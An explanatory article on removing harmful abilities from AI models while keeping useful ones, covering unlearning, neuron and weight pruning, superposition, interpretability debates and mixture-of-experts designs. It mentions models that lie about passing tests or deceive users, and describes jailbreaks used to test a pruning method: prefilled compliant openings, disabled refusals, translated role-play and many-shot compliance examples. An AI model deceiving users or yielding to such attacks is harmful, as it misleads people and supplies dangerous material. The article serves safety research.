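# Separating the safe parts of an AI model from the harmful ones

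## What keeping the safe parts would mean

A large AI model can be useful on nearly every task and harmful on a few. It may explain chemistry well but also explain how to build a bomb, or write good software but sometimes lie about whether it passed its tests. Developers who find such a fault can train the model further or put filters around it. A more ambitious proposal is to keep the parts of the model that produce good behaviour and remove the rest. Researchers have tried this by cutting weights out of finished models, training models to forget, withholding harmful text from training, building models with removable modules, and retraining from an earlier version. How well these methods work depends on whether good and bad behaviour come from different parts of the model, and on exactly what the developer wants to remove.

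### Code and weights

The proposal would be unremarkable in ordinary software. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a video game character who speaks a line because a programmer put it there. If the line is offensive, the programmer can find and delete it, and the rest of the game runs as before.

An AI model has readable code too, but very little of it. *microgpt*, published by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in February 2026, fits everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of Python. The program reads about 32,000 first names and learns to generate new ones, such as "kamon" and "karai". A complete chat system takes more code, but still not much by the standards of commercial software. In *nanochat* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison put Karpathy's version at around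 8,000 lines, including the web interface. The code describes how to adjust and use a set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Microgpt has 4,192 weights, while current large models have hundreds of billions.

Suppose someone wants microgpt to stop producing names that contain "qu". The model learned this pattern because the two letters tend to appear together in the training names, and no line of the program mentions them. The pattern is stored somewhere in the model's 4,192 numbers, along with every other regularity it has learned. Adding a line of code that rejects any name with "qu" in it would work, but it would only filter the output and leave the network unchanged. Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* explains that when a network fails on some kind of case, its developers add labelled examples of that case and train it again instead of rewriting a function.

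### How a network computes and learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the list through a series of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The basic unit of a layer is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing negative values with zero. Layers also contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The numbers that pass through the network for a particular input are called activations. They change with every token, while the weights of a finished model stay fixed.

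Training sets the weights, starting from random values. Each step runs the model on a stretch of text and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Microgpt trains for 1,000 steps, and its loss falls from about 3.3, the value for pure guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37.

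Pretraining runs this loop on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as the sample conversations that turn a text completer into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The standard training loop doesn't sort the weights by subject. A page about vaccines and a page about nerve agents can both change any weight in the network, so a single weight can reflect both. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built" because the developer chooses the data, the architecture and the training goal, while the internal structure emerges from training. That structure may still have distinct parts, as a plant has roots and leaves.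 But nobody designed them, so researchers have to find them and check whether they correspond to anything a person would call safe or harmful.

### Knowledge, capability and disposition

"The harmful part" can mean at least three things. Knowledge is information the model has learned, such as which mutations help a virus spread between people. A capability is something the model can do when someone prompts or trains it to, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. A disposition is what the model tends to do across situations, such as deceiving its users when the truth would make its work look bad.

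The three can vary independently. Fine-tuning a model to refuse questions about viruses gives it a new disposition but may leave its knowledge of virology unchanged. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which calls dispositions "propensities", describes a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. It can find the best allocation but regularly fails to because of that bias. In tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either alone.

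They also point out that more of a capability never hurts performance in the standard way of modelling it, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. One of their examples is a choice between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars, which are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average. A reckless model picks the 1% chance and an overcautious one picks the certain 10 dollars, so both do worse on average than a model that picks the 50% chance. A developer can sensibly want a model to know nothing about weaponised viruses, but having no caution is also a fault, so it isn't obvious that cutting anything out is the right way to correct a model's caution.

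### Deleting the harmful part, keeping the safe part

Keeping only the safe part of a model is different from deleting the harmful part, because much of what a neural network has learned is neither safe nor harmful. The two operations would be the same in a program made of two unrelated functions. But writing instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen and writing instructions for making a vaccine both require grammar, arithmetic, laboratory vocabulary and the ability to put steps in order. Deleting the harmful part can leave these general abilities alone, while keeping only the safe part requires identifying them and carrying them over, because the safe part won't work without them.

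If a developer deletes only what they recognise as harmful, any harm they miss stays in the model. Keeping only what is known to be safe avoids this, but it also removes anything useful that the developer hasn't recognised. Both approaches have to keep the machinery, so a model without a harmful skill may still have most of what it needs to relearn that skill.

The line between a model's safe parts and its harmful ones is partly a matter of choice. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the example of asking a model to "forget" how to help with bomb-making. The request could cover only step-by-step instructions or extend to broadly relevant chemistry, and nothing inside the network determines which.

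### An example with two units

In a toy example of what can go wrong, a layer has two hidden units (neurons between the input and the output) with activations h = (h₁, h₂) = (3, 1) for some input. Later weights combine these two numbers into a useful output and a harmful one.

(a) The useful output is h₁ and the harmful output is h₂. Setting h₂ to zero reduces the harmful output from 1 to 0 and leaves the useful output at 3, because each unit produces only one of the outputs.

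(b) The useful output is h₁ + h₂ = 4 and the harmful output is h₁ − h₂ = 2. Now zeroing either unit damages the useful output and fails to remove the harmful one. Zeroing h₁ cuts the useful output to 1 and leaves a harmful output of −1. Zeroing h₂ cuts the useful output to 3 and raises the harmful output to 3. We can still separate the two outputs by removing a direction instead of a unit. The harmful output depends only on how far h points in the direction (1, −1), and the part of (3, 1) along this direction is (1, −1) itself. Subtracting it leaves (2, 2), for which the useful output is still 4 and the harmful output is 0. Removing the part of h along (1, −1) works for every input because that direction is perpendicular to (1, 1), the direction that determines the useful output.

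(c) The useful output is h₁ + h₂ = 4 again, but the harmful output is h₁ = 3. The harmful direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1). The harmful output is now 0, and the useful output has dropped from 4 to 1.

If the useful output is u·h and the edit removes direction v from h, that output loses (v·h)(u·v)/(v·v). The loss is zero for every input only when u and v are perpendicular, so that u·v = 0. The value of u·v is 1 − 1 = 0 in (b) and 1 in (c).

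In case (c), an editor who knew exactly how the later weights compute the useful output could still get both outputs right by moving the 3 to the second unit before clearing the first, giving (0, 4). But this takes detailed knowledge of the part worth keeping, and it saves only one useful output. If a second useful output is h₁, it is the same number as the harmful output, so no edit to the units can keep one and remove the other. Real layers have thousands of units, and many later computations read from them. These layers also represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions (superposition), so some overlap is to be expected.

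### Two tests and a reference point

Every method of separation can be judged by how much the model loses that it should have kept and by how easily the harmful part comes back.

The first test rules out some trivial successes. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) mentions the extreme case, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Such a model has, in a sense, forgotten the harmful material, but it is useless. Less extreme methods involve a trade-off between how much of the target ability is removed and how much of the rest is kept. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove programming ability from several models by zeroing the neurons that were much more active on code than on general text. In the largest OPT model they used (a model from Meta with 6.7 billion weights), removing about 80% of the performance on code also removed 20% of the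 performance on general text. With a loss of only 5% on general text, they could remove about 35% on code. The trade-off also depended on the pair of tasks. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect if overlap is the problem.

The second test concerns what is left inside the model. In case (b), the developer could leave h = (3, 1) alone and only set to zero the later weights that compute the harmful output. The useful output would be 4 and the harmful output 0, which is a perfect score on the first test. But the two units would still differ, and a little training on those later weights would bring the harmful output back. After the subtraction that gave (2, 2), the two units are equal for every input, so no choice of later weights can recover the difference. To recover it, training would have to change the weights that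 feed the units.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) makes the same distinction for real networks, between a model that lacks the internal mechanism for a task and one that only performs badly at it. It cites earlier studies in which abilities that seemed gone returned after fine-tuning on very few examples. Pruned models can also relearn a removed concept quickly.

Neither test has an obvious pass mark. A model may legitimately lose a useful skill that came from the harmful data, and almost any removed ability will come back if someone trains the model on it for long enough. Researchers therefore usually compare the treated model with one trained from the start without the harmful data, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls the "golden reference point". Yoon and colleagues state the standard formally. Let D be all the training data, F the forget set (the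 data whose effect should be removed) and R the retain set (everything in D outside F). Training involves chance, so each dataset yields a probability distribution over possible models. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution as training on R alone, and approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance. Yoon and colleagues would like to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that meet one of these definitions, though much safety work uses it for anything that stops a model from giving certain answers.

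Comparing the treated model with the reference model changes how to interpret both tests. If the treated model relearns the removed material much faster than the reference model learns it for the first time, the treated model probably kept some of it. A lower score on the forbidden questions is not always better, because the reference model may get some of them partly right from other sources. A treated model that refuses them all would then differ from the reference model.

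For large models, the retrained reference model is mostly hypothetical. *Gradient Routing* could retrain from scratch because its main comparison used a model with 28 million weights. Training a frontier model takes thousands of processors running for months, and *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls retraining "computationally prohibitive" for modern language models. The TOFU benchmark avoids this problem by fine-tuning a model on questions and answers about invented authors, so producing a version that never saw some of those authors takes little compute. Yoon and colleagues also accept a smaller-scale retraining study, or the last version saved before training on the forget set began, provided the researchers state what the substitute does and doesn't approximate.

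Even where someone can build the reference model, a safety team doesn't always want it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that became better at mathematics by training on worked solutions its developer had no right to use. Unlearning is correct by the reference model's standard only if it also removes the extra mathematical skill. A developer trying to keep the safe parts of a model would rather keep that skill.

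Dispositions fit the scheme worst because there may be no forget set to leave out. No one can list the documents that taught a model to deceive the way one can list papers on virology. If the trait appeared during a known round of fine-tuning, the version saved just before that round is a reasonable stand-in for a model that never learned it. If the trait developed over a long stretch of reinforcement learning, the training text was the model's own answers, and the version saved before that stage also lacks the useful skills the model learned during it.

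## How far a trained network divides into parts

Pochinkov and Schoots could remove part of a language model's coding ability with modest harm to its other abilities, but the harm grew quickly when they removed more. A better method might do less harm, but only to the extent that coding and ordinary prose use different neurons. Researchers have looked for such divisions at several scales, from single neurons to the large blocks called experts in some recent models.

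### Neurons with several meanings

If one neuron responded only to dogs and another only to trucks, a developer could remove what the network knows about trucks by deleting one neuron. But early studies of image models found many polysemantic neurons, which respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous, in the model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

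The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, and people often use the two terms interchangeably. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes them. Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, is one possible cause. (A feature is a property of the input that the network tracks, such as whether a text is in Korean.) Two features spread over two neurons can make both neurons polysemantic without superposition, as in case (b) of the earlier two-unit example, where a single subtraction separated the two outputs perfectly. With more features than neurons, the features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so removing some features must damage others.

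Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. Each input x is a list of feature values, which the network compresses into a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstructs. It computes h = Wx and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. Training penalises the squared error in each feature, weighted by the importance that the experimenters assigned to it. They also controlled sparsity, which is how often a feature is absent from the input.

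With five features and two hidden units, the result depended on sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, each made of features pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account, explains that if "dog" and "heart" are active at once in this arrangement, their sum may look like "apple". Sparser features are active together less often, so they cause this mistake less often and the network gains more by packing them in. Most features of real text, such as those for Korean or nerve agents, are very sparse.

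The pentagon also shows how removing one feature damages the others. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144°. If an editor deletes the direction of feature 1, its two neighbours each lose cos²72°, or about 10%, of their strength, and the other two each lose cos²144°, or about 65%. The four remaining features then lie on a single line, two on each side of zero. Features 2 and 3 are on the same side, with about 90% and 35% of their strength left, so a weak feature 2 is indistinguishable from a strong feature 3.

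Deleting a direction does much less damage in a large layer. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, it weakens another, randomly chosen direction by about 1/4,096 on average. Deleting k directions weakens it by about k/4,096, so removing a subject that takes up 400 directions would weaken everything else by roughly 10%. But features probably aren't placed at random. If virology lies close to vaccine research, removing virology will mostly damage the nearby knowledge that a developer most wants to keep.

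Some of the overlap may also be between features with unrelated meanings. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) looked for pairs of such features that interfere with each other in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. Interventions based on patterns common to both models also shifted the predictions of much larger ones, up to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. This kind of overlap is therefore not just an accident of one training run, and removing a harmful part could have similar side effects in many models.

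*Signal in the Noise* found its features with sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for untangling superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries are non-zero. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one feature, but the results have been mixed. According to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, by 2024–2025 different teams were getting different sets of features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Someone who deletes an entry therefore can't be sure what else they are removing.

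### Clusters in the weights

Modularity can also be measured without interpreting individual neurons. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as connections. The strength of each connection was the absolute value of its weight. They used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups.

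Their measure of success is the normalised cut, or n-cut, which is low when the network divides well. For each group, they divide the total strength of the connections that leave the group by the total strength of all connections at the group's neurons, counting internal connections twice. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions. Suppose two input neurons connect to two output neurons, and each input has a weight of 9 to its own output and 1 to the other. If each input is grouped with its own output, the connections leaving each group have a total strength of 2, and all connections at its neurons have a total strength of 20, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If all four weights were 5, the same grouping would give 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.

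Filan and colleagues found that trained networks were typically more clusterable than networks with fresh random weights. Training also changes the distribution of weights, which could lower the n-cut without creating any meaningful structure, so they also compared each network with copies whose weights had been shuffled. The trained networks were often more clusterable than these copies too. In the group's earlier experiments on small image classifiers, networks were much more clusterable when trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step.

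This suggests that training produces some modular structure, but it's weak evidence for separability. A network can be more clusterable than chance and still have many connections between its clusters, and the n-cut doesn't show whether a cluster corresponds to anything a developer would want to remove. The measure also fits language models poorly. Their layers all read from and add to one running list of numbers, the residual stream, so a neuron in an early layer can influence every later layer directly. Removing neurons and measuring what the model loses is a more direct test of separability.

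### Removing the ability to code

In the experiments of Pochinkov and Schoots, the forget set was code and the retain set was general text with most of the code filtered out. They gave each neuron a score,

score = (average activity on the forget set) / (average activity on the retain set + ε),

where activity is the absolute value of the neuron's activation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6, while one that averages 0.6 and 0.5 scores about 1.2. They deleted the top-scoring 2% of neurons, recomputed every score on the damaged model, and repeated this for 50 steps. The recomputing matters because another part of a network sometimes takes over a task when the part that normally does it is gone.

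In the largest OPT model, the removal could raise perplexity on code 64-fold while doubling it on general text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so the model became 6 bits per token worse on code and 1 bit worse on general text. The removal was plainly selective, but doubling perplexity on general text damages a model badly, and few developers would release it in that state.

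Most of the selectivity came from one kind of layer. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention heads with feed-forward layers (also called MLPs), which process each token's numbers separately and contain most of what people call neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots measured the largest gap, in percentage points, that they could produce between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text.

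| Model | Pruning feed-forward neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

An "attention neuron" here is one of the numbers that an attention head passes on. Removing whole heads worked less well than removing either attention neurons or feed-forward neurons. In three of the four models, the feed-forward neurons were more specialised than the attention neurons. This would make sense if heads mostly do general work that both code and prose need, such as fetching an earlier word, but Pochinkov and Schoots warn that the pattern could depend on the task.

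Pythia, the least separable of these language models, was also the only one trained without dropout. This surprised Pochinkov and Schoots, who had expected dropout to spread each ability over redundant neurons and make it harder to remove. The result fits the clustering results of Filan and colleagues. One family of models is weak evidence, especially since Pythia differs from the others in more than dropout, but it suggests that how a model is trained can affect how separable it is.

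These experiments used an earlier generation of models, none with more than 7 billion weights. They also score neurons by how active they are, and a neuron can be very active on code without doing much to produce it.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Intervening on a network is a better way to find which parts matter. Causal tracing, a method for locating facts, starts from a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model completes with "Seattle". The researcher adds noise to the activations for "Space Needle" until the model stops answering "Seattle", then restores the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, the fact seems to pass through that layer. Such experiments suggested that facts pass through feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, and researchers took this as a reason to edit facts there.

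Peter Hase and colleagues tested that reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For many facts, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer changed the fact. The two were almost unrelated. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little, and their success depended far more on the choice of layer than on the tracing result. They also tried other versions of the editing problem, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and tracing still helped very little.

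This result makes sense because information about the Space Needle passes through many layers on its way to the output, and a change at any of them can alter the answer. A developer may therefore not need to find where a fact is stored to change what the model says about it, but changing the answer is then poor evidence that the fact is gone. Infobae reports a study by two Anthropic fellows in which 14 of 23 models treated to remove knowledge about cyberattacks still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

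### The 2026 dispute over single-purpose neurons

Until recently, most researchers assumed that single neurons were the wrong thing to study because superposition mixes several features into each one. Two works from 2026 dispute this in different ways.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, meaning the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They measured m, the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, and tested a candidate circuit C by holding every neuron outside it at its average value. With M for the whole model and ∅ for the model with every neuron held at its average,

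faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A value of 1 means the circuit alone does the task as well as the whole model. They also ran the reverse test, called completeness, which holds only the circuit's neurons at their average values. The result should be near 0 if nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

In Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 200 of about 459,000 feed-forward neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Arora and colleagues argue that previous work missed this because it looked at the output of each feed-forward layer, after the layer had mixed its neurons' values together. Looking at the neurons before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's influence removed the remaining difference in size from the sparse autoencoder circuits. In a second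 task, small groups of neurons handled an intermediate step, such as identifying a city's state before naming the state capital, and adjusting those neurons changed the model's answer.

The evidence that the circuit is complete comes from a removal test. With 200 neurons held at fixed values, the model can no longer make verbs agree with their subjects. The test measures only that task, so a circuit can count as small and complete even if every neuron in it also serves a hundred other tasks.

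The second work, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, makes a claim about neurons in general. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had helped establish the older view, published the essay in October 2026 and calls it a working hypothesis. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each of those two sides is a "pole". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

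He thinks researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In his account, neurons grow by "recursive generalisation", coming to detect more related patterns as training goes on. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for an arbitrary mixture. He says the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This contradicts an earlier explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, which says researchers had tested neurons like this one for a shared property and found only cats and cars.

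Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% is a rough figure, which depends on how weak an activation counts and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. In many of the cases where it seemed to have an unrelated function, the next word was "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it used only the preceding text. When he examined small samples in more detail and counted only strong activations, he put the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

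The headline comparison is with 2023, when Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a fair comparison. The 2023 figure was for GPT-2 XL, a much older model. When Cammarata went back to that model, he judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports, a figure with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. So about three quarters of the rise occurred without a change of model and must come from better tools or looser criteria.

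Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break what activates a neuron into simple conditions and then groups similar ones. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method found about five distinct meanings per neuron. The essay examined a different model, but a good part of the disagreement is probably about how finely to divide a neuron's meanings. For example, Cammarata treats "Do it yourself" and "iy" as one job, while an algorithm that compares meanings could easily put them in two clusters.

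Other critics accept more of the evidence but question how much it shows. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of top models' inner workings below 0.01%. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because identifying what a neuron does is a small part of understanding how a network computes with it. Until the forthcoming technical companion paper appears, the Qwen3-32B numbers are best treated as one informed group's estimate.

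### From readable neurons to separable behaviour

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one job that a person can name, a developer might not be able to find and delete the harmful parts by reading through a list of those jobs. Nanda objects in the Hindustan Times article that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Neither neuron is harmful by itself, and a developer couldn't detect the plan from a list of their jobs.

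The same applies to the earlier example of growing a pathogen and making a vaccine. Even if each neuron for laboratory vocabulary and the order of steps had a single interpretable function, deleting any of them would damage the model's instructions for both.

A developer can delete neurons to remove a harmful behaviour without damaging any behaviour worth keeping only if the harmful behaviour depends on at least one neuron that the others don't need. Whether neurons have one meaning or several doesn't determine whether such a neuron exists. A V-shape detector has one meaning, but the network needs it to recognise cats, cars and foxes. The more general a neuron's function, the more behaviours will share it. Both units in case (b) had several meanings, yet its two outputs could still be fully separated.

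In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata calls "deception" a useful initial frame and expects the building blocks behind deceptive behaviour to have fine structure of their own. He doesn't claim that harmful behaviour comes in single neurons, and he thinks it may be easier to map the whole network than to extract one concept like deception from it. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he now sees neurons less as nouns than as control flow, each letting some things through and keeping others out. If so, deleting a neuron resembles deleting an "if" statement that many parts of a program use.

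The *Neuron Persona Library* gives a rough idea of how many neurons can affect one trait. It pushed each of a language model's 442,368 feed-forward neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Each neuron produced two replies, so at least 17,110 different neurons could change the answer. Pushing a neuron isn't the same as deleting it, and many of these neurons may normally have nothing to do with the model's identity. But if so many neurons can affect a trait, a developer who deletes the few that seem responsible for it has little reason to think the rest won't affect it.

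Larger models may divide somewhat more cleanly, since Cammarata reports that they learn narrower neurons. One of his examples tracks the feeling of vindication when something cheap outperforms its costlier rival. A model with neurons that specific might also have some for one particular step in making a nerve agent, which almost no harmless task would need. Dedicated neurons are most plausible for knowledge, since facts about the Titanic, for example, are useful in few other contexts. Coding ability shares more with the rest of the model, as the pruning losses show. A disposition like deceiving users has to operate across many subjects, so it's the least likely of the three to have its own neurons, though a direction in the activations could still control it.

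Readable neurons would still be valuable to someone editing a model, who could see what a deletion would damage before making it instead of finding out from a benchmark. But these neurons are only in the feed-forward layers. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes those layers as already fairly sparse and tractable on the podcast page for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, and he expects attention and the residual stream to need different tools.

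### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models have visibly separate parts. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its feed-forward layers with sets of parallel ones, called experts, and uses a small router to pick a few experts for each token. This reduces computation because most of the weights are unused for any given token. If the experts were divided by subject, as one might expect from the name, with one handling chemistry and another law, a developer could remove the dangerous one.

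In a mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts separately for every token in each layer that contains them, typically picking between two and eight. With 40 of these layers and eight choices in each, a 500-token answer involves 160,000 selections. Nothing in the design requires the selections to follow subjects that a person would recognise. An expert may specialise in something, but deleting it affects every token that the router would have sent to it, whatever the topic. The attention heads aren't divided among the experts.

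Many current designs also include shared experts, which run on every token. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, give the layer's output as

h(x) = Σ gₛ(x) + Σ rₑ(x) fₑ(x),

where the gₛ are the shared experts, the fₑ are the routed ones, and rₑ(x) is 1 if the router picks expert e for this token and 0 otherwise. The purpose of the shared part is to hold what every token needs, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. That does separate general machinery from more specialised machinery, to some degree, and general machinery is exactly what makes harmful abilities hard to cut out of ordinary networks.

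The division into shared and routed experts doesn't separate safe behaviour from harmful behaviour. Meng and colleagues looked in four of these models for neurons that support safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and found them in both kinds of expert. Their density in the shared experts was between 0.63 and 0.89 times their density in the routed ones. Cammarata's audits also suggest this, since he found mixture-of-experts models and ordinary ones "roughly similar" in how readable their neurons are. Experts would line up with what a developer wants to remove only if training pushed them to, which is the idea behind the switchable modules listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

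## Cutting out the weights behind harmful responses

Deleting individual weights can remove a behaviour much more precisely than deleting whole neurons. Each feed-forward neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has about 12,000 weights attached to it, and even if the neuron contributes to something harmful, most of those weights may not. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism* (2026), Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights needed for language models to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for malware. Deleting a tiny number of them made harmful answers much rarer and left most other abilities nearly intact. The models kept the knowledge behind the harmful answers, but this is still some of the strongest evidence that developers can remove something harmful from a finished model.

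### Scoring each weight twice

The method, called B-TAP, gives every weight two scores. The first estimates how much the weight helps the model produce harmful responses:

harm score = w × g(harmful),

where w is the value of the weight and g(harmful) is the gradient of the loss on a harmful response. Deleting a weight changes it by −w, so the loss should change by about −w × g(harmful), which is the harm score with its sign reversed. If a weight's harm score is −0.2, deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.2 and make the harmful response less likely. The weights with the most negative scores are the candidates for deletion.

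The second score estimates how much the weight matters for ordinary answers:

benign score = |w × g(benign)|,

where g(benign) is the gradient of the loss on a harmless response. This score ignores the sign because any weight with a large effect on ordinary answers is risky to delete, whichever direction the effect goes. The harm score keeps its sign because some weights make harmful responses less likely, and those should stay.

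Suppose one weight has a value of 0.5, a harmful gradient of −0.4 and a benign gradient of 0.02. Multiplying its value by each gradient gives a harm score of −0.2 and a benign score of 0.01. A second weight has a value of 0.8, a harmful gradient of −0.5 and a benign gradient of 0.6, so its harm score is −0.4 and its benign score is 0.48. B-TAP deletes the first weight but protects the second, which contributes twice as much to the harmful response, because the model also relies on it for ordinary answers.

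To do this for a whole model, B-TAP sets the weights with the most negative harm scores to zero, except any that are also among the weights with the highest benign scores. The list of protected weights was ten times as long as the list of candidates for removal in the two Qwen models tested and about 17 times as long in Llama, so the procedure strongly favours keeping weights.

Both scores are approximations. They assume that the loss changes linearly as a weight shrinks to zero and that every other weight stays the same, but B-TAP deletes tens of thousands of weights at once. B-TAP therefore has to be judged by how the pruned model behaves.

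The harm scores came from 412 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and answers from a version of the same model that no longer refused. The benign scores came from 412 ordinary instructions and answers. The scoring worked much better on plain text than on text in the model's chat format. The team guesses that the chat format's markers make the scoring pick out weights that handle the format itself. They then tried lists of different lengths on another 100 AdvBench requests. Among the versions that gave few harmful answers, they chose the one that did best on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

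### Results on harmful requests

The main experiments used three models that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 14 and 32 billion weights. B-TAP deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, about as many as three to seven feed-forward neurons have.

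These models refuse most direct harmful requests, so Orgad and colleagues tested them with jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's refusals. In one test, they supplied the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. In a harder test, they also disabled the model's refusals. An automated grader, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 for a refusal or a harmless reply to 1 for a fully compliant harmful one. The table gives the largest reduction in this score with TriviaQA accuracy falling by no more than 5 percentage points.

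| Model | First words supplied | First words supplied and refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.0% | 90.8% |

These figures are for AdvBench, which also supplied the requests used to choose the weights. The results were weaker in a separate test with 150 prompts and the harder attack. Pruning lowered the Llama model's score from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller pruned Qwen model scored 0.13 and the larger one 0.46. At 0.46, a determined attacker could still get a good deal of harmful material out of the model.

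Results also varied with the type of jailbreak. When the team translated harmful requests into nine languages and added a role-playing instruction, pruning reduced the average score by more than 99% in all three models. They also filled the prompt with up to 256 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With 256 examples, pruning lowered the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 0.286 to 0.021, but Llama's only from 0.425 to 0.239. With 16 examples, the pruned Llama model scored slightly higher than the original.

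Two controls suggest that the choice of weights matters. In the first, the team deleted random weights, matching the original deletion in the number removed from each component of the model and in the sizes of the weights. This changed neither the harmful answers nor the general abilities. In the second, they kept the top-ranked weights and deleted the next ones on the list. This reduced harmful answers less than deleting the top-ranked weights did, and the gap was larger under stronger attacks. The weights just below the cut-off therefore also contribute to harmful answers.

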